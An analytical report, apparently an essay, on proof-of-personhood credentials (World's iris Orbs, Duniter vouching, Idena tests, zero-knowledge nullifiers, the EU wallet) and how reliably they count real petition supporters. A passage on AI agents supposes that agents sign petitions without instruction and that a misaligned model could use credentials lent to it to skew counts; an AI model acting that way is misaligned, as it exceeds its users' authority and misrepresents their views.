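The scan excludes people who live far from an Orb or in countries whose regulators have banned it. Eye disorders may also make it less accurate, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. In April World planned to install enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles to put most residents within five to ten minutes of one. But World has scanned only 18 million people in three years, or about six million a year worldwide, so a country that needed a count next month could not enroll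 its population from scratch in time.

### Why the error rate must fall as the register grows

Each newcomer has to avoid a false match with everyone who enrolled earlier. Let *p* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number already enrolled. The chance that the system wrongly blocks a newcomer is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| False matches per comparison | Newcomers blocked at 18 million enrolled | At 1 billion | At 8 billion |
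|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1.8% | 63% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.02% | 1% | 7.7% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Even with one false match per billion comparisons, the system would turn away about 160,000 honest people by the time it had enrolled 18 million. It would become useless long before it had enrolled everyone in the world.

An issuer can reduce false matches by requiring iris codes to be more similar. Two codes from the same eye are rarely identical, because lighting and eyelids interfere, while codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits. The software declares a match if the share of disagreeing bits is below a threshold. Daugman, who developed iris codes, predicted one false match in 3.1 million comparisons at a threshold of 33% and one in 1.1 billion at 30%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later ran 1.2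 trillion comparisons and found rates of one in 3.4 million and one in 2 billion at those thresholds. Daugman's software automatically lowers the threshold as the register grows, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*.

Using both eyes helps far more. If the system blocks a newcomer only when both eyes match the same earlier person, and false matches in the two eyes are independent, a false match rate of one in a million per eye becomes one in a trillion for the pair. Even with 8 billion people enrolled, the system would wrongly block only 0.8% of newcomers. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another part of the white paper, concludes that World has to work this way. A system that blocks anyone with a single matching eye would break down at a few million users.

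Requiring both eyes to match means that a returning cheat gets through if either eye fails to match. World's early, deliberately cautious estimate was that the software would miss 0.5% of true matches per eye, or about 1% for the pair. This share does not change as the register grows, because only the cheat's own earlier record can expose the second attempt.

NIST (2026) measured this trade-off for one algorithm with 500,000 people enrolled. With one eye, cutting false alarms from 1% of searches to 0.1% raised the share of missed matches from 1.2% to 11.3%. With both eyes, the same cut raised the share of missed matches only from 0.51% to 0.61%. This is good evidence for using both eyes, though World's register is much larger than the one tested.

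The remaining errors would be uneven because iris patterns are less random in some populations than in others, with West African irises near the low end. Daugman's figures imply that, at the same one-eye threshold, the least random group would have almost 60 times as many false matches as the most random. An issuer that used a single threshold everywhere would therefore turn away more honest people in some countries than in others.

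Face recognition is far too inaccurate for this purpose, although it would be more convenient because most people already carry a camera. Daugman takes one false match per 1,000 comparisons as a good benchmark for faces. At that rate, comparing every pair in a group of 38 people, 703 pairs in all, would more likely than not produce at least one false match. The best face software also cannot tell identical twins apart, whereas their irises differ as much as those of strangers.

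### Vouching

People with no identity documents and no Orb nearby may still have friends who can vouch for them. In a web of trust, existing members confirm that they know a newcomer, and the pattern of connections helps expose fakes. The app BrightID verifies people this way.

Ğ1 is the first currency of Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies that pay members a basic income. To join, a newcomer must get certifications from five members and be within five steps of at least 80% of the best-connected members. Each member can give at most 100 certifications and must wait five days between them.

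Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many fake identities five colluding members could create under Ğ1's limits on certifications and distance. Douceur had warned about this kind of collusion. In the worst case, the five could create about 20 billion fakes in a network that had 2,590 members in April 2020. That is unlikely, because every well-connected member would need to have certified all five attackers, and hardly anyone has that many friends.

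Isenmann therefore tried a simpler attack on a map of the real network, starting from 100,000 random groups of five members. A group could typically add about 100 fakes, because each member can certify 100 people and each fake needs certifications from all five. The fakes could then certify more fakes, but these were usually too far from the real members to qualify. A few well-placed groups reached about 1,500 fakes, which would be more than a third of the enlarged network. The strategy wastes many certifications, so a cleverer group could add more.

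These figures ignore the five-day wait. At that pace, an attacker needs about 16 months to give out 100 certifications. The wait would prevent a quick attack but not a patient one, and it also limits how fast an honest community can grow. A newcomer may also need a long time to find five members who know them well enough. Recent migrants and isolated people may never manage it, while a sociable person with two separate circles of friends might get in twice. Adler and colleagues note that vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they are unique.

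### Gatherings and tests at the same moment

Nobody can be in two places at once, so if all participants have to attend a gathering at the same hour and each person present receives one token, nobody can collect two. Organizers of these "pseudonym parties" don't need names, documents or scans. Two cryptocurrency projects, PopCoin and Encointer, enroll their users at physical gatherings.

The tokens have to expire by the next gathering, or the same person could return under a new pseudonym and hold two valid tokens. People therefore have to repeat enrollment, which takes an hour or so plus the wait for the next date. This suits a vote on a fixed day better than a petition that runs for months. It excludes people who can't attend because of work or illness, and anyone who is afraid to be seen there.

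To get extra tokens, a cheat has to bring other people and take their tokens afterwards, or persuade a local organizer to hand out tokens for people who never came. The second method is easier, and an organizer in a remote place could invent a whole gathering, so someone from outside has to observe.

Idena, a blockchain project, moved the idea online. Its users all take a short test at the same time, solving picture puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. A person has time to solve only one set. But an AI system that can solve the puzzles can take the test ten thousand times at once, so holding the test at a single time no longer limits each person to one credential. Adler and colleagues had already judged such puzzles a poor defense against capable AI.

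### Several issuers

All these methods leave somebody out, which is one reason to want more than one issuer. Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to avoid an issuer they distrust, and do not want one organization to decide who can take part. But they limit each person only to one credential per issuer, so someone who enrolls with three issuers can open three accounts on a service that accepts them all. They accept this because someone with three accounts can do far less damage than someone with 100.

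That is reasonable for a discussion forum, but a factor of three can easily reverse a count. Suppose 40,000 people support a proposal and 60,000 oppose it. If each supporter uses three credentials and each opponent uses one, the proposal wins by 120,000 to 60,000, even though every credential belongs to a real person and no issuer has broken its rule.

The usual safeguard against double participation, a code called a nullifier, would not catch one person using three credentials. Software derives this one-way code from a credential's secret and the name of the particular count, so using the same credential twice in a count gives the same code. Three credentials contain three different secrets, so they give three different codes and look like three people.

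The simplest solution is to accept credentials from only one issuer. This excludes everyone who cannot or will not enroll with that issuer and gives it great power over the result.

Issuers could instead remove duplicates among themselves. If two issuers rely on the same national identity card, each could privately check whether the other has already used a card's number. But a company that scans irises and an agency that reads passports have no data in common to compare unless one starts collecting the kind of data the other uses. Some people will have chosen their issuer to avoid handing over that data. An organizer could also pick issuers whose members should not overlap, such as neighboring states that each enroll only their own residents.

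If none of this is possible, the organizer can still publish a range. Suppose three issuers' credentials account for 250,000, 200,000 and 150,000 signatures. At least 250,000 people must have signed, assuming the largest issuer enforces its limit of one credential per person. The total could be as high as 600,000 people, but only if nobody signed with credentials from more than one issuer.

### Who has a credential at all

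Even with one perfect issuer, a count of credential holders includes only the people who signed up, not the whole public. Orbs have verified about 0.2% of the world's population. In the spring of 2026, only about 1.1 million of World's 17.9 million sign-ups were in North America. Even if all of them endorsed a proposal, that would reveal little about what North Americans want, because they live near an Orb or traveled to one, were willing to have a company scan their eyes, and may well differ from their neighbors in other ways.

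Official credentials should eventually reach more people, but EU wallets are voluntary too. Geert Peters, a product manager at the identity company Mobile ID, told a conference in Riga that the wallets face a chicken-and-egg problem, El Español reports. People have little reason to get a wallet while few services accept it, and services have little reason to accept it while few people have one.

In the earlier example, a campaign claims two million supporters in a country of fifty million. If five million citizens hold a credential and two million of them sign, the campaign has proved that it has two million supporters. That is 40% of credential holders, but support in the whole country could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 45 million people are all opposed, to 94%, if they all agree. Signing up more volunteers would narrow that range only slowly, and a random sample of the whole population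 would narrow it much faster.

A low count is also hard to interpret. If 50,000 credential holders back a protest, it has at least 50,000 supporters and may have millions more who never enrolled. A government that took 50,000 as the size of the movement would repeat the Shah's mistake.

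## Counting people without learning who they are

Some people who could get a credential won't, because they fear where their names will end up. Cryptography lets a petition's organizers count them without learning their names. How well it protects them depends on who holds each piece of information during the process.

### One petition from start to finish

Suppose the residents of a city petition for a new bridge, and an issuer gives each resident, including Ana, one credential.

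1. Ana's phone picks a very long random number, her secret, which never leaves the phone. It puts the secret through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. This code is her commitment.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is a resident who has no credential yet, and adds its digital signature to the commitment. Only the issuer can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the issuer's public key. The issuer now knows Ana's name and her commitment, but not her secret.
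3. The petition opens under the name "bridge-2026". Ana's phone hashes her secret together with that name, and the result is her nullifier for this petition:

   nullifier = hash(secret, "bridge-2026")

4. The phone also makes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the sender knows a secret whose commitment the issuer has signed, and that the nullifier comes from this secret and this petition's name. The checker sees neither the commitment nor the issuer's signature on it.
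5. Ana sends in the nullifier, the proof and her message of support. The petition's software checks the proof and compares the nullifier with those already on the list.

The public list might begin like this, with invented codes:

| Entry | Nullifier | Proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41c9… | Valid | Counted |
| 2 | b07e… | Valid | Counted |
| 3 | 41c9… | Valid | Rejected, same nullifier as entry 1 |
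| 4 | 9d52… | Invalid | Rejected |

Anyone can download the list and recount it with the issuer's public key and the petition's name. The organizer can't add supporters who lack credentials, because their proofs would fail. The organizer could leave out real signatures, but Ana can look for her own nullifier and complain if it is missing.

Semaphore, an open-source toolkit for anonymous groups, uses a published list of commitments instead of the issuer's signatures. Its software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code represents the whole list. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets Ana prove that her commitment is on the list without showing where.

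Publishing the list of commitments makes an inflated headcount easier to detect. An issuer that signs commitments privately could sign 50,000 extra ones without anyone noticing, but if the list is public, anyone can ask why a city of 400,000 people has 450,000 commitments. The list still can't show that each commitment belongs to a real person.

### The same person on two petitions

Ana later signs "library-2026". Her phone hashes the same secret with that name and gets a different code. Without the secret, nobody can calculate one code from the other or tell that both came from the same secret. The issuer can't either, because it can't recover Ana's secret from her commitment.

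This works only if the secret is truly random. If an app derived it from a nine-digit national identity number, the issuer could try all one billion possibilities within minutes. If the issuer chose the secret itself, it could look Ana up on every petition.

The name in the formula also has to change with each petition. *BioBind* (2026) describes a design for biometric credentials that gives each person one stable pseudonym per application. That suits a forum, but a petition website that used it would attach the same code to everything Ana signed there. Semaphore can have a similar problem if developers choose the wrong name. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes a version in which the hash usually includes the group's number, so a person's code would be the same for any two petitions within one group.

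Unlinkable signatures also prevent anyone from counting how many different people signed a set of petitions. If the bridge petition has 50,000 signers and the library petition has 40,000, a joint campaign can't truthfully claim 90,000 supporters, because some people may have signed both. The lists show only that the number of different people is between 50,000 and 90,000.

### Where the anonymity can fail

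Most threats to Ana's privacy come from outside the formula. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) examines several of them in a related proposal to let websites check that there is a person behind each visitor. A person shows an official credential to one issuer and gets a limited supply of anonymous tokens to spend at websites.

If the issuer and the website compared their records, they would find no shared code, but they could match times. If Ana gets her credential at 2:02 and a signature arrives at 2:05, she is an obvious suspect, especially if few others enrolled that afternoon. Porcelli's remedy is to collect tokens well before using them. A dishonest issuer could also use a different signing key for each person, so that the key identified that person. People can prevent this by accepting only a key that the issuer has published for everyone.

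Small groups are harder to protect. If 38 of the 40 credential holders in a village sign, each holder is 95% likely to have signed, however good the cryptography. A petition can create such groups by accident if it reports signers' town, age group and occupation, or if it shows which issuer each signer used and one issuer has few members. A live counter adds another risk, since a manager might see the total rise by one just as an employee puts down a phone. Organizers can limit published totals to large groups and add signatures in shuffled batches.

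Ana's phone also sends its network address to the petition's website. Her internet provider can see that she visited the site, even if it can't read what she sent. Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers, hides her address from the site. The provider can still see that she uses Tor, which alone may attract attention in some countries.

Ana can check her own signature by calculating her nullifier for a petition and looking it up on the public list. A police officer who gets her secret from her phone can do the same for any petition and use a match as evidence against her. She could erase the secret after signing, but she would also lose her credential.

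People also lose phones. If Ana keeps a backup of her secret with a company, that company can find out everything she has signed. If the issuer replaces her credential, her new secret gives a new nullifier and she can sign the bridge petition a second time. Canceling the old credential doesn't help, because her earlier signature is already on the list and nobody can tell which one is hers. The organizer could prevent the second signature by accepting only credentials issued before the petition opened, but then anyone who loses a phone before signing can't sign.

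Checking whether a credential has been canceled can also expose its holder. If a website asks the issuer about one particular credential, the issuer learns which website the holder is using. Downloading the whole list of canceled credentials is safer, as is having credentials expire on a fixed date. Porcelli points out that a state can still stop someone from getting new tokens by canceling their official credential, though tokens already on the person's device work until they expire.

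### The European wallet

The EU's digital identity wallet could bring government-backed credentials to hundreds of millions of people, but its early versions work differently from the bridge petition. The wallet holds an ordinary signed file. To make it, the issuer combines each fact about the holder with a random number, hashes the result, and signs a list containing all the hashes and the public key of the holder's device. Ana can then reveal that she is over 18 without revealing her name.

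But a website that receives this file also receives the issuer's signature and the device's public key. Both are the same every time Ana shows the file, as Lehmann explains in workshop slides, so either can serve as a serial number. Even if Ana hid her name from ten petitions, the organizers could still work out that one person had signed them all. A study for Germany's national consumer federation warned about this kind of tracking, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*.

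The planned remedy is to give each wallet a batch of credentials and use each only once. Organizers then can't match one use to another, but the issuer, which made every credential, could keep copies of the signatures and trace their use. Such tracing would take a lot of storage and constant contact with the websites, so a government might reasonably say that it would never happen unnoticed.

Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Traces* that a dishonest issuer can make the credentials so that any website with a short tracing key can identify their holders, and the holders can't detect it. They also propose fairly simple changes that would prevent this. A government would have to choose to misuse the system, but people in countries where that is likely have the most reason to care.

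In Porcelli's proposal, Ana's wallet shows the file once, to an issuer of tokens, instead of showing it to every website. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. This is called a blind signature, and it works rather like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer can't recognize a token later, even with the website's help.

A limit on tokens per person is hard to enforce. The token issuer counts how many tokens it has given to each pseudonym, but the current wallet design lets people hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, delete them and make new ones. A person may also have more than one wallet. The issuer could check whether Ana had used the same official credential before, but single-use credentials are meant to make this impossible. They stop others from tracking Ana but also help her collect a second set of tokens, so a petition that used the tokens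 would have no reliable headcount.

A better wallet would make a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier, as Ana's phone did. The European Commission has published two specifications for such proofs, and one method takes less than a second on a phone. But neither specification covers pseudonyms, the published version of that method still reveals at least one fact about the holder, and the Commission's reference app doesn't enable the proofs. The wallet's technical framework still requires a pseudonym that limits each person, but the current design doesn't support it.

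Germany plans to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027, without pseudonymous logins, and Sweden doesn't expect to release one before 2028, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. An organizer who wants an anonymous count of Europeans next year will probably need another kind of credential.

Governments may also prefer less privacy. Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) point out that truly anonymous credentials make it impossible to catch people who lend them out, for example by selling proofs of age. They expect this to become an argument for keeping weaker protections, such as batches of single-use credentials.

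### Whether AI has broken the cryptography

The assumption that AI can't break strong cryptography looks less safe than it did in 2024. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of previously unknown weaknesses that AI companies had reported to the government. Three days later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

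The companies haven't named the affected methods. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics but pose no immediate threat to the public, according to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. Experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* took the warning as a sign that AI was adding to the risk for 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. The European wallet's single-use credentials rely on elliptic-curve signatures, and many zero-knowledge proofs also use elliptic curves. This doesn't mean either is broken, but nobody outside a small circle can currently rule out that the new findings apply to them.

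Anthropic's published results are less worrying for a petition. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the cipher AES. None of these attacks affected a system in use. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* adds that the same work produced limited, preliminary improvements in attacks on Poseidon. Version 3 of Semaphore uses Poseidon as the hash function for its commitments and Merkle trees, according to its documentation. This result is therefore the closest to the counting method, but it is far from reversing a commitment.

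If someone could forge the issuer's signature, they could make a million credentials without enrolling anybody, and every entry would pass a recount. If someone could reverse the hash, they could recover people's secrets from their commitments, calculate the nullifiers and find out who had signed what. The issuer can replace a weak signature method before the next petition, but it can't recall lists that people have already downloaded, so anyone who signs today has to trust that the hash will still be secure in twenty years.

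NIST's new standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are available as replacements and don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic separately found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of those standards and said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Cryptographers who reviewed the work told Fortune that a practical attack was still very far off, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. A wallet whose designers can swap one method for another will be safer than one built around a single method.

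### What people give up to enroll

All of this protects Ana after she enrolls. To enroll she may have to hand over a passport or an iris scan, and regulators have repeatedly objected to how World, the iris-scanning project, collected its data:

- Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw consent.
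- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ruled in May 2024 that the face and iris images were unnecessary and excessive. The commissioner also objected to World's keeping them for up to ten years to train AI.
- Bavaria's regulator, which led the EU inquiry, ordered World in December 2024 to give people a proper way to delete their data. World appealed, arguing that its newer system made the data anonymous.
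- Brazil's regulator barred World in January 2025 from paying people for scans, because payment could interfere with free consent.
- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court found that World had used cryptocurrency to induce consent and had not properly assessed the risks.

The Bavarian order makes it harder to count each person only once. If an issuer deletes Ana's iris code, it can't recognize her when she comes back, so she can get a second credential. The issuer could prevent this by keeping enough data to recognize her, but then it wouldn't have fully erased her record. Making credentials expire when the data is deleted would help, but Ana could still sign a petition, have her data deleted, enroll again and sign a second time.

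World replies that its system reduces surveillance. It says the Orb sends the images to the person's own phone and keeps no copy, and that websites see only a proof. World argues that without such proofs, websites overrun by bots will demand names and documents. Adler and colleagues make a similar case for personhood credentials in general. They fear that institutions with no better option will build systems that link a person's legal identity to a full record of what they do online.

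Recent leaks support this part of the argument. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity photos from Tea, a dating-safety app for women that had promised to delete verification photos. That October the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside company might have exposed identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to settle disputes about their age. According to a study that Porcelli cites, one company serves more than 60% of the websites that check ages under US state laws. The company often requires a face photo, an identity document and the name of the website the person is visiting.

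Critics answer that people can replace a leaked passport but not their eyes. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the NSA, objected in 2021 that deleting the images achieves little if World keeps codes that match future scans. World now splits each code among operators so that no single operator holds a usable one. This is a real improvement, but people still have to trust the operators not to combine the pieces, and trust that the Orb deletes the images it takes. World's argument is strong where the alternative is uploading a passport to every website, but weaker for a petition that used to ask only for a name, because an iris scan adds to the data collected.

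Some people can't enroll. A system built on the European wallet leaves out people from other countries who live in the EU without the right credential, and anyone without a suitable device. Their exclusion distorts a count most when the question concerns them. Suppose that 20% of a country's residents have no credential and 80% of them support a proposal on migrants' rights, compared with 45% of everyone else. Support among all residents is 52%, but the count would show 45% even if every credential holder took part.

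Dissidents who are able to enroll may still be wise not to. In 2004 the Venezuelan government circulated a list of several million people who had petitioned to remove President Hugo Chávez. Most of them had signed under their own names, as a verifiable petition requires. In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list with household surveys and estimated that after its release, signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

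Nullifiers would have hidden who signed, but the issuer would still know who had enrolled. Enrollment reveals little if almost every adult has a credential for banking or taxes, but if the opposition sets up its own issuer, its list of enrollees is a list of suspected opponents. Dissidents are safer with a credential that their neighbors also hold for everyday purposes, although in practice this often means relying on the state they oppose.

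### Checking a list without names

The South Coast air agency could at least contact people whose names were on the emails and ask whether they had sent them. Nobody can do this with the bridge petition. The organizer could pick 100 nullifiers at random and ask their holders to reply anonymously with a new proof, but if a corrupt issuer had made credentials for nonexistent people, its software could send the replies.

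An auditor could check the issuer's members instead. Suppose a national issuer has five million members, and the auditor visits 300 chosen at random from its enrollment records. If all 300 are real people with one credential each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the credentials are fake. The check doesn't reveal who signed any petition, but it requires the issuer to keep a list of members and show names to outsiders, which dissidents fear.

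An issuer that passes the audit could still have 50,000 fakes, one percent of five million, and all of them might sign the same petition. If that petition has 100,000 signatures, half of its support could be invented. If the petition listed names, an auditor who managed to trace ten signers chosen at random would miss the fraud only about once in a thousand tries.

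## When credentials are rented, sold or handed to AI agents

Even if every credential in a count belongs to a real person, somebody else may be using it. The issuer examined Ana only once, when she enrolled. When the bridge petition receives her signature, its software checks only that the sender knows the secret behind a valid credential. Ana's brother could send the same proof from her phone, as could a stranger who had bought the secret from her. The nullifier would still stop anyone from using her credential twice, but the petition might count someone else's view instead of hers.

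In credential renting, real people sell or lend the use of their credentials, or give it up under pressure. An employer, for example, can use staff credentials without paying by making staff unlock their phones and hand them over for ten minutes. Idena, a blockchain project whose members all take a test at the same time, provides the best evidence of how extensive this practice can become.

### Idena's hired test-takers

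Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman's *Compressed to 0* covers Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Every one to three weeks, members had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles made by other members. In each puzzle, a set of photos told a story in one order and made no sense in another. The puzzles worked as a test of whether different people stood behind the accounts. A quick person could occasionally keep up two accounts, or very rarely three, but bots failed throughout the period.

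Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of what each account earned, and anyone with the account's secret key could close the account by withdrawing that money. A seller who kept the key could take the buyer's payment, then withdraw the locked money and close the account. The buyer would also need somebody to pass the next test.

Operators got around this by hiring people to take Idena's tests and keeping the keys themselves. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 a round for half an hour's work or less. The study puts the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay that wage and keep most of the reward. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people willing to do this. Some operators altered the software so that the people taking the test never saw their keys. A video from an operator in Egypt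 showed children at work, though they may have thought it was a game.

In *Sybil Minions*, on bford.info, the computer scientist Bryan Ford describes a model in which an attacker pays helpers out of the income from false identities and doubles the number of identities every round. Participants in the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* were less worried, because they reasoned that an attacker could grow only by bringing in more real people.

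At first nobody could measure the problem, because each hired account ran on its own server and looked independent. In March 2021 Idena let accounts join declared pools. Each pool needed only one server, which saved money, but got only one vote. Many operators accepted these terms, which made their pools visible.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool they found accounts that made the same transaction at the same time or one right after another, which suggests that one party held many keys. With minor exceptions, rewards flowed to the operator and never came back. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022 these 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards.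 Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

The evidence of control is strong, but it is less certain that the account holders didn't understand the arrangement, since some may have knowingly let an operator handle the chores. The authors doubt this because nobody advertised such a service or complained publicly of being cheated by one, and because operators with about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people. Either way, one operator decides what hundreds of accounts do, so the distinction hardly matters for a headcount. The true share of accounts under such control may be higher than 40%, because the authors did not trace control in 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of the accounts.

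Idena members outside any pool had only 27% of the accounts but 89% of the votes, which they used to change the rules. They could do this only because the pool operators wanted money and were willing to give up votes to save on servers. An attacker who wanted to fake support would keep the votes by leaving the accounts undeclared.

Ohlhaver and colleagues blame the practice of paying people to prove that they are human, because it also rewards whoever can organize those people cheaply, and large organizers have lower costs. They propose replacing a single global identity with many overlapping ones, based on the groups people belong to, and giving extra weight to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. That might stop one faction from taking over a vote, but it wouldn't produce a headcount, because some people's support would count for more than others'.

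Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the study is partly the project's own account of its failure. Idena responded by tying rewards to the money that members keep locked in their accounts, at a rate that falls as the amount grows. According to a description on Coindar, individuals get a higher rate of return than pools. Two of the three largest operations, each with well over 1,000 accounts at its peak, shut down after this and later rule changes. Idena's profile on Karma now describes its identities as "puppet-resistant". That may be true as long as the operators want a profit, but someone trying to win a vote might accept a loss on every account.

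### Sold World IDs

World has had trouble with outright sales. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* (2023) reports that in May 2023, people in China who couldn't get the app were buying biometric data from sellers in African countries to collect sign-up bonuses. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* also described a trade in iris scans. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports that the sellers were offering verified credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that a World ID once cost $30. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that in 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT again accused World of creating a black market in verified accounts. It is still unclear how many World IDs have been sold.

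WorldDAO's *Operations*, another part of the copied white paper, names "identity sale" as a threat and proposes several defenses.

The most convenient defense is a face check at the moment of use, where the phone compares a selfie with a picture taken at enrollment. World began a pilot in September 2024 to curb sales and thefts, according to Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*. A face check makes a World ID much less useful to a buyer in another country, but it does little against renting, because the holder can look into the camera whenever the renter asks. WorldDAO also concedes that an ordinary phone is easier to fool than an Orb.

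Requiring people to return to an Orb would be more secure, but no petition organizer can ask half a million signers to do that. Idena's regular tests also suggest that operators will keep bringing people back as long as it makes them money.

Someone who has sold a World ID can reset it by returning to an Orb, getting a new one and deactivating the old one, so the buyer may be unable to use it the next day. But a buyer who wants to sign one petition needs the credential for only a few minutes, and a later reset doesn't remove the signature.

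World could also revoke credentials in bulk if it found that an Orb's software was insecure or that the organization running it was fraudulent. Honest holders would then have to enroll again. Revocation requires knowing which credentials are bad, and a rented credential looks like any other.

### Credentials in the hands of AI agents

People can now also lend their credentials to software, and World encourages it. In March 2026 it released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate a World ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World later opened it to ordinary users, who can connect agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Self Protocol's *Register an Agent* describes a similar system, which starts with a proof made on the person's phone.

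According to Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, a person sets up AgentKit by having one Orb scan and then registering a digital wallet's address in a public directory called AgentBook. The agent can then use the wallet to show that a unique human is behind it, without revealing who.

A limit of one per person can still work when people hand their credentials to AI agents. Exa, a search service for AI agents, counts free trials per person, so two agents backed by the same World ID share one quota. A petition could use the same rule, so a person with fifty agents would still get one signature.

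But a signature sent by an agent may not reflect its user's opinion. If Ana tells her agent to sign the bridge petition, her support is as real as if she had clicked the button herself. If she tells it to sign whatever she would probably like, the signature is a guess about her views. If she connected it to buy concert tickets and it signs on its own, she may not know that the petition exists. The petition receives the same proof of personhood in all three cases.

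Many people's agents may also run on the same AI model, so a change in that model could affect thousands of signatures at once. A count of a hundred thousand such signatures might measure only one model's judgment. This matters most if the model is misaligned, because it could use the credentials people had already lent it without renting any.

An organizer can refuse proofs from wallets in AgentBook or ask everyone who signs for a fresh face check. World already offers both kinds of tool. In October 2026 it launched a set of tools for banks that combines checks for a live person with agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). A face check would at least require Ana to pick up her phone, but it can't show that she read the petition.

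### How many endorsements must be real

Although an organizer can't tell which endorsements are rented, it is possible to work out how many of them must be real. Suppose *N* credentials exist, attackers can rent at most a share *r* of them, and *V* verified endorsements arrive. In the worst case, every rented credential endorses this one proposal, so

real endorsements ≥ *V* − *rN*.

With 500,000 endorsements, 10 million credentials and an *r* of 2%, attackers control at most 200,000 credentials, so at least 300,000 endorsements are real. If *r* could be as high as 5%, the count would no longer guarantee that any of the endorsements were real, though they still might be.

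Even a small share of a large register is many people. In a poll open to all 18 million people the Orbs have verified, 2% is 360,000, so the first 360,000 endorsements would not guarantee any real supporters. In Idena in May 2022, *r* was at least 40%, so a proposal would have needed support from more than 40% of all accounts before the formula guaranteed one real supporter.

An organizer who can't exclude delegated credentials has to subtract them separately. If people have lent another 3% of the 10 million credentials to agents that might act without instructions, subtracting those 300,000 reduces the guaranteed number of real endorsements from 300,000 to zero.

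A vote with two sides needs a larger margin, because a rented credential can shift the lead by two if its owner would otherwise have voted the other way. With 200,000 rented credentials, a lead of less than 400,000 could be false.

*r* is hard to measure. An auditor could visit a random sample of members and ask them to produce their credentials, but this would catch only those who had sold theirs outright, not those who had rented them out for an afternoon and got them back. A better test would be to offer a random sample money for the use of their credentials and count how many accept. That number would depend on the price, so an honest organizer would have to report *r* at specific prices, saying, for example, that it is probably below 2% at $10 and might be much higher at $100.

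### What a rented crowd costs

Credentials do make a fabricated crowd more expensive. The known prices are rough, but they allow a comparison for 200,000 voices:

| What the attacker buys | Price for one | Price for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake comment to the FCC, 2017 | About $0.50 | $100,000 |
| Idena account for one round, at what it earned | $2 to $14 | $400,000 to $2.8 million |
| World ID, at the alleged black-market price | $30 | $6 million |

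The World ID price comes from a single allegation, and no one is known to have tried to buy 200,000 at once. The price would presumably rise as a buyer ran out of the people most willing to sell. Even so, a World ID seems to cost about 60 times as much as a fake comment. At that price, the $4.2 million spent on the broadband industry's FCC comments would have bought only 140,000 World IDs.

Whether a higher price deters an attacker depends on how quickly votes increase with the money the attacker spends. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. One proposed way to limit rich voters is to give each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A wallet with 10,000 tokens then gets 100 votes. But if its owner splits the tokens evenly among 100 wallets, the wallets get 10 votes each, or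 1,000 in all.

Bennett and colleagues proved that under the square-root rule, an attacker who splits money across wallets gains votes at least in proportion to the budget, even with a fixed fee per wallet. Supporters of the rule had hoped such fees would discourage splitting. When the researchers applied the rule to past votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, they found that about $75,000 would have been enough to capture a $300 million vote. The same money in one wallet would have bought less than half a percent of the votes needed.

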